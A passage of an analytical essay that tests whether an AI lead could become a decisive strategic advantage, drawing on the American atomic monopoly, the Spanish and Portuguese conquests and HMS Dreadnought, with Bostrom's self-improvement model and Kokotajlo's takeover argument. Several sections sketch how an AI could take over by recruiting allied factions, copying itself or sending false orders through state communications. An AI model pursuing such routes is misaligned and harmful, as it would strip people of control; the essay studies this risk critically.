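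That November, newspapers reported that he had urged war at once. Russell (1948), in a letter to *The Times*, denied it and said he had urged the democracies to be prepared to use force if necessary, and to make this perfectly clear to Russia. *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?* defends him by distinguishing a conditional threat, meant to prevent war, from a call for war. This accurately describes his public position, but the difference had become rather small by 1948, when he privately expected the threat to fail and still wanted the West to be ready to carry it out.

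Quester's main explanation for American restraint, as Blackwell reports it, is that a liberal democracy could not start a war of mass destruction in cold blood. The Spectator (1947) had made the related argument that a peaceful power would have scruples about using the bomb, so it could not count on other countries to believe its threats. Quester also doubts that an attack would have solved the problem for good, because the United States would have had to keep inspecting, and perhaps bombing, every country capable of a nuclear programme. With a few dozen bombs at most before 1949, it would also have risked losing Western Europe.

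There also seemed to be no hurry. The strategists told Russell that in a few years the West would be in a better position and the Soviet Union would still have no atomic bomb. The Soviet test came less than sixteen months after he wrote this down. American intelligence gave no warning of it, according to a War on the Rocks review of a history of atomic spying. A government that overestimates its lead will tend to put off using it, so it can lose even a potentially decisive lead before deciding what to do.

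### How the lead ended

The Soviet Union had help in catching up. The physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall and the machinist David Greenglass passed it information from the Manhattan Project, and its first bomb closely followed the American plutonium design. The bombing of Hiroshima had also shown that a bomb would work, which was the most important unknown, and had given the Soviet government an obvious reason to pay for one.

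Bostrom compares this race with five others between the two superpowers. His table gives the years, and he estimates the gaps in months.

| Technology | First | Second | Gap, months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 |
| Hydrogen bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 | 36 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 |
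| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 |

The median gap is 20 months, and Bostrom concludes that a few months to a few years is typical. The length of each gap depends on which events are counted. The figure of 36 months for the hydrogen bomb makes sense only if the count runs to the full-scale Soviet test of 1955, since the 1953 device was much weaker. For intercontinental missiles, the table seems to use the first deployment, although the Soviet Union was ahead in test flights. All six races also involved two rich states that badly wanted the same thing, so a poorer or less determined rival would probably take longer to catch up.

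Bostrom suggests that mathematical inventions may resemble AI more closely, because they need no new factories. His example is public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key. British government cryptographers had the main ideas in the early 1970s, and academics found them independently in 1976 and 1978. So a secret lead of several years is possible even when no physical obstacle slows rivals, at least if outsiders don't know there is anything to copy.

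The gap between two countries' first tests is also a poor measure of the forces each side has. The United States had 170 nuclear weapons in 1949, the year of the first Soviet test, and 1,169 by 1953. Bostrom therefore says that the United States may have had a decisive military advantage, or been able to get one, for some time after its monopoly ended.

### Could an AI lead reinforce itself?

An AI-risk writer can reply that the monopoly was never a fair test, because the United States hardly tried to exploit it. American factories built only four bombs in 1947, but they built 43 in 1948 and 123 in 1949, after the government ordered a larger stockpile and new tests showed that it could grow quickly. If wartime production had continued, the United States might have had a large arsenal while the Soviet Union had none. This argument is persuasive, although peacetime priorities were probably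 not the only obstacle. The writer can also argue that the United States could have won without destroying the whole Soviet Union, if the loss of Moscow and the main arms factories had been enough to force a surrender. That is doubtful, because the Soviet Union had just lost more than 20 million people to the German invasion without surrendering.

The more important part of the reply is that an AI lead could grow by itself. A bomb does not help to build the next bomb. If two countries produce bombs at the same steady rate and one starts four years earlier, the ratio between their arsenals shrinks every year. An AI that does AI research does help to build its successor. In one of Bostrom's models, while people do nearly all the work, an AI's capability *I* grows as

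d*I*/d*t* = *cI*,

where *c* is their constant effort. This means steady doubling, every 18 months with the numbers he chose. Once the AI contributes as much to the research as people do, its own work is added to theirs:

d*I*/d*t* = (*c* + *I*)*I*.

The next doubling takes only 7.5 months, and capability grows about a thousandfold in just under 18 months. Suppose that two projects follow this path, with one always six months ahead of the other. When the leader enters the second stage, it is about 1.3 times as capable as its rival. Twelve months later it is 2.3 times as capable, and just before the 18 months are up, nearly 70 times.

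Bostrom offers the model only as an illustration. In it, capability becomes infinite after 18 months, which cannot happen. In reality, the leader might reach a limit first and slow down while its rival caught up. For the reply to succeed, the fast growth would have to last long enough to open a large gap, and the rival would have to be unable to close it by theft. Bostrom argues that theft might not work, because an AI project might need fewer people who could become spies, and a rival too far behind might not be able to use what it stole. But the Manhattan Project was extremely secret and still leaked to the Soviet Union.

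The leader would then have to turn its research advantage into forces or some other means of coercion before the rival caught up, and be willing to use them. Bostrom argues that a state able to disarm everyone else without killing anybody would be much more tempted to do so than Truman was. Sechser and Fuhrmann's theory supports this. If AI let a state disable an army or take a disputed island with little loss to itself, its threats would meet the two conditions that nuclear threats fail, and the poor record of nuclear coercion would be a bad guide to coercion with AI. But the target would still care more about keeping what it had than the challenger cared about taking it.

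In 1945, no other country could answer an American atomic attack with atomic bombs of its own. A state that leads in AI today might lack this advantage, because it would face rivals with nuclear arsenals. To dominate them, it would have to be able to find and disable nearly all their weapons, or to stop those that got through, and trust that ability enough to risk its own cities.

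## The conquistadors: how small forces defeated empires

Between 1519 and 1533, two small Spanish expeditions captured the rulers of the Aztec and Inca empires, the largest states in the Americas, and took their capitals with local help. A few years earlier, Portuguese forces of about a thousand men had begun seizing the main trading ports of the Indian Ocean. Historians call the Spanish adventurers conquistadors, and the AI literature sometimes uses the word for the Portuguese too.

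These cases seem to contradict the experience of the American nuclear monopoly, when the strongest country in the world did not dominate its main rival. Hernán Cortés started with about 500 men and brought down an empire in little more than two years. An AI system that could do the same would not need the support of a great power.

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) uses the conquests to argue that a conqueror does not have to fight the whole world at once. It describes conquest as largely diplomatic, with the newcomer beating or winning over one group at a time and using each group's soldiers against the next. Kokotajlo was disputing a view he had heard from several people, including Grace and Christiano, that taking over the world requires more power than the rest of the world combined. On that view, a new AI in a laboratory, with little money and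 no army, would have to belong to a state that is already enormously powerful or grow much faster than everyone else for a while.

### The three campaigns

Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, and its capital, Tenochtitlan, an island city in a lake, had more than 200,000. On the way inland, Cortés fought some of the local peoples and allied with others who resented Aztec rule. The emperor, Moctezuma, received him in the city, and Cortés took him hostage in his own palace and governed through him. The expedition was illegal, and in 1520 a Spanish force twice the size of his own arrived to arrest him. Cortés left 200 men to guard the emperor, defeated the newcomers near the coast and added the survivors to his army.

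When Cortés got back, the capital was in revolt. Moctezuma died, and the Spaniards fought their way out by night with heavy losses and took shelter in Tlaxcala, a state hostile to the Aztecs. They returned in May 1521 for the final assault, which succeeded. By Kokotajlo's figures, Cortés then had about 1,000 Spaniards, 16 cannons, 13 boats and 80,000 to 200,000 allied warriors, against 80,000 to 300,000 Aztec warriors and 400 boats.

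Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during an epidemic and at the end of a civil war in which the emperor, Atahualpa, had just defeated his brother. Atahualpa agreed to a meeting, where Pizarro ambushed him, killed his attendants and took him prisoner. For months the Spaniards gave orders through their captive. Then they killed him and, with the help of some Inca generals, took Cuzco, the capital. They set up a puppet emperor, Manco Inca, who later rebelled and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but could not retake Cuzco. The Spaniards also fought a civil war among themselves, and they did not fully control the region until 1572.

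In 1506, Afonso de Albuquerque helped the king of Portugal draw up a plan to take the strategic ports of the Indian Ocean and shut everyone else out of its trade. Portugal was a small, fairly poor country, and some of Albuquerque's enemies had more cannons than he did. In *Reassessing Portuguese military superiority in Asia in the sixteenth century*, the historian Roger Lee de Jesus (2021) dates the conquest of Goa to 1510, Melaka to 1511 and Hormuz to 1515, and says Albuquerque tried to take Aden in 1513 but failed. Kokotajlo is therefore too generous in saying that Albuquerque had completed the plan by 1513.

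| | Cortés | Pizarro | Albuquerque |
|---|---|---|---|
| European soldiers | About 500 in 1519, about 1,000 in 1521 | 168 in 1532 | Usually about 1,000 |
| Aim | The Aztec empire | The Inca empire | Strategic ports |
| Epidemic among the defenders | From 1520 | Before and during his arrival | Not a factor |
| Did the defenders have gunpowder? | No | No | Yes |
| Local allies | Tens of thousands by 1521 | Inca factions | Yes, in many fights |

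From these campaigns Kokotajlo draws four lessons. A small force can occasionally conquer large parts of the world quickly even if

1. it has only a minuscule share of the world's resources and power;
2. its technology and its diplomatic and strategic cunning are better than its enemies', but not that much better;
3. it knows very little about the place when it starts;
4. its own members are fighting each other.

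He concludes that a small AI could take over "in mildly favorable circumstances" more easily than people sometimes assume. Better software for drones, missile defence, hacking, intelligence analysis and propaganda might be enough, without swarms of microscopic robots or an ability to talk anyone into anything. He adds that a human faction that won a war with the help of AI advisers might find that the advisers had become its rulers.

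Kokotajlo acknowledged that he was not a historian, that he had worked from Wikipedia, and that he had not heard of Albuquerque until the morning he wrote the post. He called the cases suggestive but said they proved nothing about AI. In a follow-up, *predictions questions about conquistadors*, he wrote down predictions with probabilities, then read William Prescott's 1,400-page nineteenth-century history of the conquests of Mexico and Peru and scored them against it.

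### Was the technological gap small?

Kokotajlo's second lesson matters most for AI, because it would mean that a modest advantage can be decisive. He supports it with a thought experiment in which Cortés gives all his equipment to 500 local warriors, trains them to use it expertly and goes home. Kokotajlo doubts that the warriors would have conquered Mexico, although they would have known the country far better than Cortés did. He infers that the Spaniards had something besides weapons, and guesses that it was experience. The Spanish had already conquered the Canary Islands and Hispaniola, and the Portuguese had been taking African ports for about a century, while the people they attacked had never dealt with anything similar.

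Prescott's book supported this guess well for Peru. Pizarro had interviewed Cortés before he set out, and the Incas knew nothing of what had happened to the Aztecs. Their rulers let Pizarro past their forts, walked unarmed into his ambush and went on obeying an emperor who was plainly a prisoner. The evidence from Mexico was weaker. Kokotajlo had given a 65 per cent probability to the claim that the Aztecs suffered from a lack of diplomatic cunning, and after reading the book he marked it "unclear". The Aztecs had extremely good intelligence about Cortés from the moment he reached their territory, but they did not understand Spanish weapons and tactics. They learned by losing battles, for example, how dangerous cavalry was to their commanders and that pikes could stop it.

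Several readers thought that Kokotajlo had understated the technological gap. The Aztecs had no steel and no horses, and their obsidian blades, though very sharp, broke against metal. One reader cited a military historian who put Native American military technology thousands of years behind the Old World's. Kokotajlo answered that the gap was large judged by results but would have looked small in advance. Both armies consisted mostly of men on foot with hand weapons, and the Spaniards' guns took minutes to reload. Some Spaniards exchanged their metal armour for Aztec cotton armour, which was more comfortable and nearly as good. After reading Prescott, he ranked horses as the Spaniards' most important technological advantage, followed by steel armour, steel weapons and guns. He added that the small fleet Cortés built on the lake may have been necessary for victory.

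Kokotajlo's answer makes the lesson harder to use. If an advantage counts as modest whenever an outsider would have underrated it, the conquests show only that outsiders can underrate an advantage, not how large it has to be for a small force to win. Comparing the three cases also favours the critics, because Albuquerque had the smallest technological advantage and conquered by far the least.

### Disease

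Readers most often objected that Kokotajlo had left out the main cause, epidemics. People in the Americas had no immunity to smallpox, measles and other diseases that Europeans brought. Readers cited estimates that about 40 per cent of the Aztecs and 60 to 90 per cent of the Incas died. If epidemics destroyed these states, their fall is weak evidence of what somewhat better weapons and strategy can do.

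Kokotajlo points out that disease did not help Albuquerque. In Mexico, smallpox seems to have arrived with the expedition that came to arrest Cortés, after Cortés had entered the capital and ruled through Moctezuma for months. It then killed his allies, including several leading Tlaxcalans, as well as his enemies. Kokotajlo also argues that if an epidemic cut an empire's strength by 90 per cent, a conqueror who had apparently beaten an enemy 10,000 times his size would in effect have beaten one 1,000 times his size, which would still be astonishing.

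The timing of the epidemic supports Kokotajlo's argument less than it first appears to. Cortés made gains before it, but by the summer of 1520 he had lost the emperor, the city and many of his men. His lasting victory came in 1521, after smallpox had spread through the country. When Kokotajlo marked his predictions, he put the chance that Cortés would have won without the disease at more than 10 per cent and possibly more than 50. Even at 50 per cent, there is a good chance that disease decided the war.

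One critic also rejected the arithmetic, arguing that an empire that has lost nine people in ten may have much less than a tenth of its former strength, because its chain of command may have collapsed and there may be nobody to bring in the harvest. Kokotajlo replied that the early epidemics probably killed closer to half, and he compared them with the Black Death, which killed between a third and a half of the people in the places it reached. He predicted that historians would find few or no cases of a small band of outsiders taking over a European country in the aftermath, though he had not looked into it. The comparison is useful but limited, because the Black Death killed invaders as readily as defenders, while most of the Spaniards in Mexico had some immunity to the epidemics there.

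In Peru the epidemic arrived before Pizarro and probably helped start the civil war he exploited. Kokotajlo accepts this but answers that civil wars are common anyway. For a time he qualified his post, saying that small forces can defeat empires "in times of chaos & disruption, at least", but he withdrew this after reading three long histories. The qualification was probably worth keeping, because Pizarro arrived during an upheaval he had not caused, and Cortés completed his conquest during another.

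### The allies

At the final assault on Tenochtitlan, at least 80 local warriors fought on Cortés's side for every Spaniard. The archaeologist David Carballo, writing for Oxford University Press (2021), calls it a "blatant falsehood" that 500 Spaniards brought down the Aztec empire by superior weapons, skill and courage. Tens of thousands of Mesoamericans took part as warriors, guides and translators. The historian Matthew Restall argues in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* that indigenous people saw the conquest as their own civil war, in which the Spaniards had an important but secondary part.

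The Tlaxcalans more plausibly joined Cortés for help against a powerful enemy than because they thought he was divine. Camilla Townsend's *Burying the White Gods* (2003) traces the claim that the Mexicans took the Spaniards for gods to writers such as Francisco López de Gómara, who published it in 1552. Gómara had been Cortés's chaplain and secretary but had never been to the Americas. Kokotajlo also rejects the claim, and his analogy is stronger without it, because modern governments still seek help against powerful enemies but don't choose allies they believe to be gods.

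Restall's account therefore does little to weaken Kokotajlo's argument, and in one respect completes it, because allies allow a small force to win without having more power than everybody else. Suppose a force that starts with 500 men can always beat an army three times its size, and a third of the losers join it after each victory. The force doubles each time and has 128,000 men after eight victories. Without recruits, it would still have 500 at most. This calculation overstates how much the conqueror gains from recruits, because they lack his weapons and training, so the growing army gradually loses the advantage that let it beat larger ones. This seems to have happened in Mexico. By 1521 the two sides were of roughly similar size, so Cortés's coalition may have been about as strong as its enemy. The view that Kokotajlo attacks is right that somebody has to assemble enough power to win,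 but that power need not be the conqueror's own.

The alliances don't explain why the Spaniards ended up ruling Mexico rather than the Tlaxcalans, who had far more soldiers and could have destroyed Cortés when he first arrived. Kokotajlo raises this question himself and answers that cunning was part of the explanation, but that most of it was "other things". That answer is weak support for an argument about takeover, because an ally can help win a war without ending up in power.

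Part of the answer may be that more Spaniards kept arriving by sea, from places that no Mexican state could attack, while epidemics kept reducing the population of every indigenous state, including Spain's allies. The Spaniards also kept turning indigenous peoples against each other. In 1524 Pedro de Alvarado marched into highland Guatemala with thousands of allies from central Mexico, and over the following years the Spaniards set the region's two main Maya peoples against each other and sometimes attacked both. An AI in the position of Cortés would need some equivalent of these advantages. It might gain reinforcements by copying itself, but its human allies would know where many of its computers were.

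### The expeditions that failed

Kokotajlo expected readers to accuse him of picking famous successes. He answered that three such conquerors from one small corner of Europe within a few decades could hardly be a coincidence, and that most of the attempts had succeeded. The Aztec and Inca empires, the two largest in the Americas, both fell at the first serious attempt. After thinking of Cortés and Pizarro, he also predicted that there would be similar stories from the same period, then searched and found Albuquerque, which is a small piece of evidence in his favour.

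But a search for successful conquerors misses failures such as that of Juan Ponce de León, who tried to found a colony in Florida and died of a wound from the fighting there. Kokotajlo later guessed that there were one or two failures of similar size for every success, and said he would love to know more about them. The three successes were also not independent, because Pizarro copied Cortés. This supports the idea that experience mattered, but it makes the three cases weaker evidence than three unconnected ones.

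The Portuguese had several clear failures. According to de Jesus, Albuquerque's commanders lost control of the operation at Aden, and the defeat showed how much weaker the Portuguese were when they could not use their ships. In 1522 a Chinese fleet soundly defeated a Portuguese one. Muslim traders on India's Malabar coast used small sailing and rowing boats to put the Portuguese under great pressure in the 1520s and 1530s. In Sumatra, the Sultanate of Aceh revived its pepper trade from the 1530s and obtained modern weapons from the Ottomans.

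Some of the famous odds are also exaggerated. Portuguese chroniclers described the defence of Cochin in 1504 as a battle between about 100 Portuguese and 80,000 attackers, or 800 to one. De Jesus puts the attackers at 5,000 at most and the Portuguese at about 130, or 38 to one. The defence was still impressive, but the Portuguese had help from Cochin's own small army and held the river crossings in a swampy lagoon, where the attackers could reach them only through narrow gaps. The estimates for Mexico, which range from 80,000 to 300,000 Aztec warriors, may be exaggerated too, and such a wide range suggests that nobody knows the true number.

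On land in the Americas, the conquistadors tended to fail against peoples who had no single central state. Alistair Hennessy, of the University of Warwick, notes that the centralised farming empires of the Aztecs and Incas fell quickly, while nomadic hunters and forest peoples stayed unconquered for centuries. The Maya of Yucatán, who were split into many small states, held out much longer than the Aztecs, and the Spaniards never controlled the whole peninsula. A conqueror who captures the rulers of a centralised state may also gain its tax collectors and labour system, but without such a state he has to subdue each group separately.

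The Spanish conquests are not unique, since Robert Clive later succeeded in Bengal by much the same method as Cortés. In 1757 Clive, an officer of the East India Company, a private trading company, won the Battle of Plassey after persuading the ruler's own commander, Mir Jafar, to change sides. The company had told Clive to stay out of local politics. Within a decade it was collecting the taxes of Bengal, then one of the richest regions of India.

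### Holding ports and ruling provinces

Albuquerque's gains for Portugal are also weak evidence of European military superiority. In *Empires of the Weak*, J. C. Sharman argues that Europeans had no general military superiority between the fifteenth and eighteenth centuries. He attributes their expansion to disease in the Americas, their deference to strong African and Asian states, and the indifference of many land powers to the sea, which Europeans controlled by default. His article *Myths of military revolution* adds that the features historians use to explain European military success, such as new gunpowder tactics, were absent from the expeditions overseas. Europeans relied on local allies and, above all, were careful not to challenge the powerful.

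One reviewer, in *Book Review* (2020), finds bargaining, intrigue and deals with lesser states perhaps the most interesting part of this explanation, and notes that the great empires often cared little about their coastal fringes. Macmillan's *A Portuguese Empire of Commerce*, an extract from a history textbook, gives more weight to Portuguese ships and guns, but it too describes the victims as small and weak states. The Portuguese took their bases from these states by force, except for Macao, which they obtained by bribery and negotiation. According to New Books Network, the historian Jorge Flores describes Portuguese India in a later period as tiny beside the Mughal Empire and the Deccan sultanates, and thinks that it survived by spying on them.

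Sharman may underrate the ships. Albuquerque's enemies did not give up Goa, Melaka or Hormuz out of indifference. Imperial & Global Forum's *Conquerors* (2016), a review of a history of the Portuguese conquests, says that none of the established powers around the Indian Ocean could have foreseen the Portuguese triumph. De Jesus credits the Portuguese with real superiority at sea in the first decades, and with some on land when they fought in trained formations of pikes and guns. Their advantage on land depended heavily on staying close to the fleet. In 1547 a Portuguese governor landed near Broach with about 1,800 men and advanced on the Sultan of Gujarat, who had around 5,000. The sultan's army withdrew to draw the Portuguese inland, but the governor saw the trap and marched back to his boats. The sultan then refused to fight beside the river.

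The Portuguese advantage in weapons did not last long in Asia. The Chinese seized Portuguese guns, copied them and used the copies against the Portuguese in battle in 1522. In 1546 a Portuguese official complained that smugglers were selling artillery to the kingdoms around Cochin, where he had counted more than 130 cannons bearing the Portuguese royal arms. Portugal's rivals in Asia already understood gunpowder and fought the Portuguese for decades, so they had time to copy what they needed, whereas the Aztecs had only two years.

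Kokotajlo does say that Albuquerque wanted only ports, so Sharman's argument does not contradict his facts, but it does limit what the case can show. Kokotajlo relies on it to show that a small force can win without an epidemic. It shows that a small force can take places that large powers do not defend very hard, but Albuquerque did not conquer those powers. An AI, or a company that owned one, might similarly gain control of some valuable part of the economy while governments were paying attention to other things, but this would be much less than Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage.

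Even in the Americas, the Spaniards did not control a whole territory once they had taken its capital. At first they governed through local nobles, and kept the existing systems of tribute and forced labour because they had nothing to replace them with. Pizarro captured Atahualpa in 1532, but the conquest of Peru took another 40 years. One commenter on Kokotajlo's predictions argued that the Spaniards had not conquered these regions in the modern sense, because most people remained outside their direct control for a long time.

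Kokotajlo replied that what matters is when the "window of opportunity" for resistance closes. A people has been conquered by time *T* if it has no realistic chance of throwing out the invaders after *T*, even if the worst consequences arrive a century later. This definition is sensible and also applies to AI, where the last chance to regain control could pass well before anyone noticed much harm. But by this definition, the conquest of Peru took longer than the story of 168 men suggests. The window was still open in 1536, four years after the ambush, when Manco Inca besieged Cuzco with a huge army. The Spaniards would probably have lost without their Andean allies, who eventually numbered more than 4,000. The Incas missed their chance partly because some of Manco's brothers sided with the Spaniards.

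### Would it work on a modern great power?

These objections leave a narrower version of Kokotajlo's first lesson, that a small actor can defeat a much larger one by directing other people's forces if the society it enters is already divided. This applies better to an AI acting for itself, or a small group using one, than to a state with better weapons. A great power that set out to dominate the world would alarm everyone and give its rivals a reason to combine against it. Cortés had so few men that he could look like a useful friend to the Tlaxcalans, who in 1519 had much more reason to fear the Aztecs than him.

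One of Kokotajlo's readers asked why such takeovers are rare today, when many countries have internal conflicts that a small, capable organisation might exploit. The reader suggested, among other reasons, that a leading power would probably punish the attempt and that there may be too little to gain. Nobody could punish Cortés on the Aztecs' behalf. Whether an AI could repeat his success therefore depends on how far modern great powers share the weaknesses of the states he and Pizarro attacked.

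*Ignorance of the attacker.* The Incas had never heard of the conquest of Mexico. Modern governments know that advanced AI exists, and some of their officials have read the warnings about it. In this respect they are more like Japan in the 1850s, whose leaders had learned from China's defeats what Western navies could do. Japan kept its independence despite a large technological gap, although its old government did not survive the crisis. The Aztecs, however, followed Cortés's movements closely and still did not know what his horses and boats could do until they had fought them. A government might likewise watch an AI closely and misjudge its abilities.

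The divisions that helped Cortés in Mexico are more like rivalries between countries today than political factions within one, because Tlaxcala had an army and opposition parties normally do not. A government that feared a stronger neighbour might accept help from an AI it did not fully understand, just as the Tlaxcalans accepted help from Cortés. The world is at least as divided as Mexico was in 1519, so an AI would not have much trouble finding an ally with a grievance and an army. The scale of the resistance would be a bigger problem, since several of the opposing states would have nuclear weapons.

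The Inca empire depended heavily on one ruler. While Atahualpa was a prisoner, his generals held back, and for months his subjects carried out orders that really came from Pizarro. Most modern states have rules for replacing a leader who has been captured or killed, so a kidnapping would gain an attacker much less. The Aztecs could also replace their rulers. They lost Moctezuma in 1520 and his successor to smallpox a few months later, but fought harder than before under a third emperor. A modern state may depend more on its communications than on any one person. An attacker who could send convincing orders through them, or block the real ones, might briefly have something like Pizarro's hold over the Incas. How long it lasted would depend on whether officers had another way to check who was giving the orders.

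## HMS Dreadnought: a leap that made existing fleets obsolete

On 2 December 1906 the Royal Navy commissioned HMS *Dreadnought*, which was faster than any other battleship and could fire far more heavy shells at long range. Navies soon called similar ships dreadnoughts and earlier battleships pre-dreadnoughts. *Dreadnought* lowered the value of every older battleship, whereas Cortés's horses and steel had made nothing the Spaniards already relied on less valuable. Britain owned more of these older battleships than any other country.

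People usually cite the ship to show that one new design can restart a military competition. Suppose a navy has 40 battleships and its rival has 20. To draw level, the rival must build 20 more than the leader does. If a new design makes all 60 worthless, the leader loses its decades-old advantage and both sides start from nothing. If AI had the same effect, a state with few aircraft carriers or stealth bombers could overtake the United States by building their replacements faster.

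Few writers seem to have applied the comparison to AI. Kokotajlo makes it in passing in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), which lists successive types of warship, each replacing the last, up to those that "were obsoleted by the Dreadnought". By this he means something like a single new ship being able to defeat the entire combined fleet of the old type. Defence writers more often use the ship to discuss other subjects. The novelist John McKeon, in *Lessons of the Dreadnought*, asked how long the American lead in conventional weapons would last, and The Japan Times (2025) compared the ship to cheap drones. The Maritime Executive's *The Dreadnought After Next* borrows the name and argues that satellites aided by deep learning will let enemies track surface warships every day. Defence in Depth's *HMS Warrior's Ignominy* (2019) does draw lessons about adopting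 AI, but from an ironclad of 1860.

### What was new

The National Interest's *The First Real Battleship* explains that battleships of the 1890s carried both large and smaller guns because naval architects expected most battles to take place within range of the smaller ones. *Dreadnought* had ten 12-inch guns, and its only other guns were light ones for use against torpedo boats. It was also the first battleship with steam turbines, which could run at high speed for long periods with fewer breakdowns than piston engines. The table compares it with the previous British class and with Germany's first dreadnoughts.

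| | Lord Nelson class | *Dreadnought* | Nassau class (Germany) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main guns | Four 12-inch, ten 9.2-inch | Ten 12-inch | Twelve 11-inch |
| Engines | Piston | Turbine | Piston |
| Design speed, knots | 18 | 21 | 19 |
| First ship begun | May 1905 | October 1905 | 1907 |
| First ship in service | 1908 | December 1906 | October 1909 |

*Dreadnought* cost a little under £1.8 million, against about £1.65 million for each of the two Lord Nelson-class battleships. Portsmouth dockyard built it in only 14 months. Comparing that with the build times of the Lord Nelsons exaggerates the achievement, because Admiral John Fisher, the head of the navy, gave *Dreadnought* heavy guns ordered for those two ships, which then had to wait for replacements.

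Guns of a single size made it easier to hit a distant target. A 12-inch shell took roughly ten seconds to travel 8,000 yards, and in that time a ship moving at 20 knots covered about 100 metres. The gunners therefore had to do the following:

1. Measure the range and estimate how fast it was changing.
2. Send the same figures to every turret.
3. Fire several guns together and watch where the shells splashed.
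4. Correct the range and fire again.

When guns of different sizes fired together, observers struggled to tell which splash belonged to which gun. With guns of one size, they could correct the aim of all the guns at once.

These improvements were large, but they do not meet Kokotajlo's definition. *Dreadnought* could fire eight of its ten heavy guns to one side, twice as many as an older battleship. A simple model by the engineer Frederick Lanchester gives a rough idea of what that was worth. If every ship in a battle can fire at every enemy, a fleet's strength is

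*g* × *t* × *N*²,

where *g* is the gunnery of each ship, *t* is its toughness and *N* is the number of ships. Doubling *g* makes one new ship equal to about 1.4 old ones. To match 40 old ships, it would need 1,600 times their combined gunnery and toughness. The model is unfair to *Dreadnought*, which could use its extra three knots to stay at a distance where older ships seldom hit anything, but that hardly closes a gap of this size.

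Navies also kept using their old battleships. Britain sent many of them to attack the Dardanelles in 1915, and Germany took six to the Battle of Jutland in 1916. *Dreadnought* missed Jutland because it was being refitted, and then served for a time as flagship of a squadron of pre-dreadnoughts on the Thames. So the new design made the old ships much less valuable, particularly in a battle between main fleets, but not worthless.

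### How long the lead lasted

Britain had the only dreadnoughts in service for 34 months, until Germany commissioned *Nassau* in October 1909. The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted over a year longer. For most of those 34 months, Britain had just one dreadnought battleship, and it commissioned three more in 1909. Its first battlecruisers, which carried similar guns but had thinner armour, entered service in 1908 and 1909.

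Britain gained its lead with an idea that was already known abroad. The Italian engineer Vittorio Cuniberti had described a battleship with twelve 12-inch guns in *Jane's Fighting Ships*, a public reference book, in 1903. In March 1905, seven months before work started on *Dreadnought*, the American Congress authorised two battleships, and the navy's designers gave each of them eight 12-inch guns. Japan began a ship in May 1905 that was meant to have twelve, but the country was short of 12-inch guns and replaced most of them with smaller ones.

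This is a case where the fielding lag explains nearly everything. If Britain and the United States both had the idea by March 1905, *L* was zero. Britain then took 21 months to put a ship into service and the United States took 58, so the window was

0 + 58 − 21 = 37 months.

Britain's lead came entirely from its dockyards and from Fisher's willingness to hurry them. If several countries know how to build a military AI system, the one that can buy the computers, test the system and train its forces first may likewise gain a lead of years without making any discovery of its own.

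### Why Britain stayed ahead

Britain stayed ahead of Germany in the number of dreadnought battleships commissioned. If the new design had wiped out Britain's advantage, Germany should have drawn level within a few years.

| | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| End of 1906 | 1 | 0 |
| End of 1909 | 4 | 2 |
| End of August 1914 | 22 | 15 |

The last British figure includes two ships that British yards had built for the Ottoman Empire and the government seized when war came. Britain also had more battlecruisers than Germany. McKeon says that within a decade Britain built more than 30 ships larger than *Dreadnought* and Germany built 28. He gives no source, and the German figure is too high unless it includes unfinished ships.

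*Dreadnought* made the old fleet less valuable, but it did not affect the shipyards, gun factories, trained crews and tax revenue that had produced that fleet. Britain had more of all these than Germany and could use them to build the new type. The German government also had to pay for a large army, which it put first again from about 1912. And it had to widen the Kiel Canal, its route between the Baltic and the North Sea, because the canal was too small for dreadnoughts. McKeon says the British hoped this expense would keep Germany out of the race. Germany joined anyway, but it didn't finish widening the canal until the summer of 1914.

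The reset did happen, in that Britain's lead in 1909 was two ships instead of dozens. This frightened the British public, and during a panic about German shipbuilding that year, crowds took up the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait". Winston Churchill, who had wanted to spend the money on welfare, recalled that the Admiralty had asked for six ships, "the economists offered four; and we finally compromised on eight". Britain kept its lead but had to pay for it again, and its naval spending rose from about £31 million in 1906–07 to more than £50 million in the plans for 1914–15.

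For AI, the parallel suggests that a state's military strength may depend on what it could build next as well as what it owns. If AI made carriers and tanks much less useful, the United States would lose much of the value of its large fleets of both. Whether it kept its lead would depend on who had the chips, power stations, engineers and factories to build the replacements. A rival could overtake it if AI changed which of these resources mattered, or if American forces were slow to give up the weapons they had. Fisher avoided that delay by building Dreadnought, which made his own fleet obsolete before a rival could.

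### Who could follow

In *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Horowitz applies his theory of adoption capacity to the battle fleets of this period. The theory implies that an innovation as expensive as a dreadnought fleet will spread mainly to rich states with experienced navies, and that other countries will look for allies or cheaper weapons. This fits most of the record. The United States commissioned its first dreadnought in January 1910, Japan and Austria-Hungary followed in 1912, and Italy and France in 1913. Russia's first was not ready until the end of 1914. CNAS (2018), an American think tank, says lasting technological advantages were hard to create in the nineteenth century, citing Germany's railways, which other countries copied fairly easily. Countries could also copy the dreadnought, but only if they could pay for it.

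Brazil had no yard that could build a battleship, so it bought two dreadnoughts from British firms. The first entered service in January 1910, the same month as the first American dreadnought and years before the first French one. That November, the crews of both ships mutinied against flogging and turned the guns on Rio de Janeiro. Brazil had also ordered a third, larger ship, but could not afford it and sold it to the Ottoman Empire in 1913. It was one of the two ships that Britain seized in August 1914. A country could buy the most advanced weapon in the world within about three years, but the purchase did not give it a navy able to use the weapon well, and the supplier might keep the weapon in a crisis. Governments that rent advanced AI from foreign companies run the same two risks.

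### What the ships achieved

Britain did not use its early lead to force anything from Germany. Fisher suggested to Edward VII that the navy should destroy the German fleet in harbour without warning, as it had attacked the Danish fleet at Copenhagen in 1807, but the government never took up the idea. The two dreadnought fleets met in strength only at Jutland, where 28 British dreadnought battleships faced 16 German ones. Britain lost more ships and more than twice as many men, and the German fleet escaped. Afterwards Britain still controlled the North Sea and continued its blockade, which did serious damage to Germany over several years. British superiority in battleships made the blockade possible, but it did not bring a quick or decisive victory.

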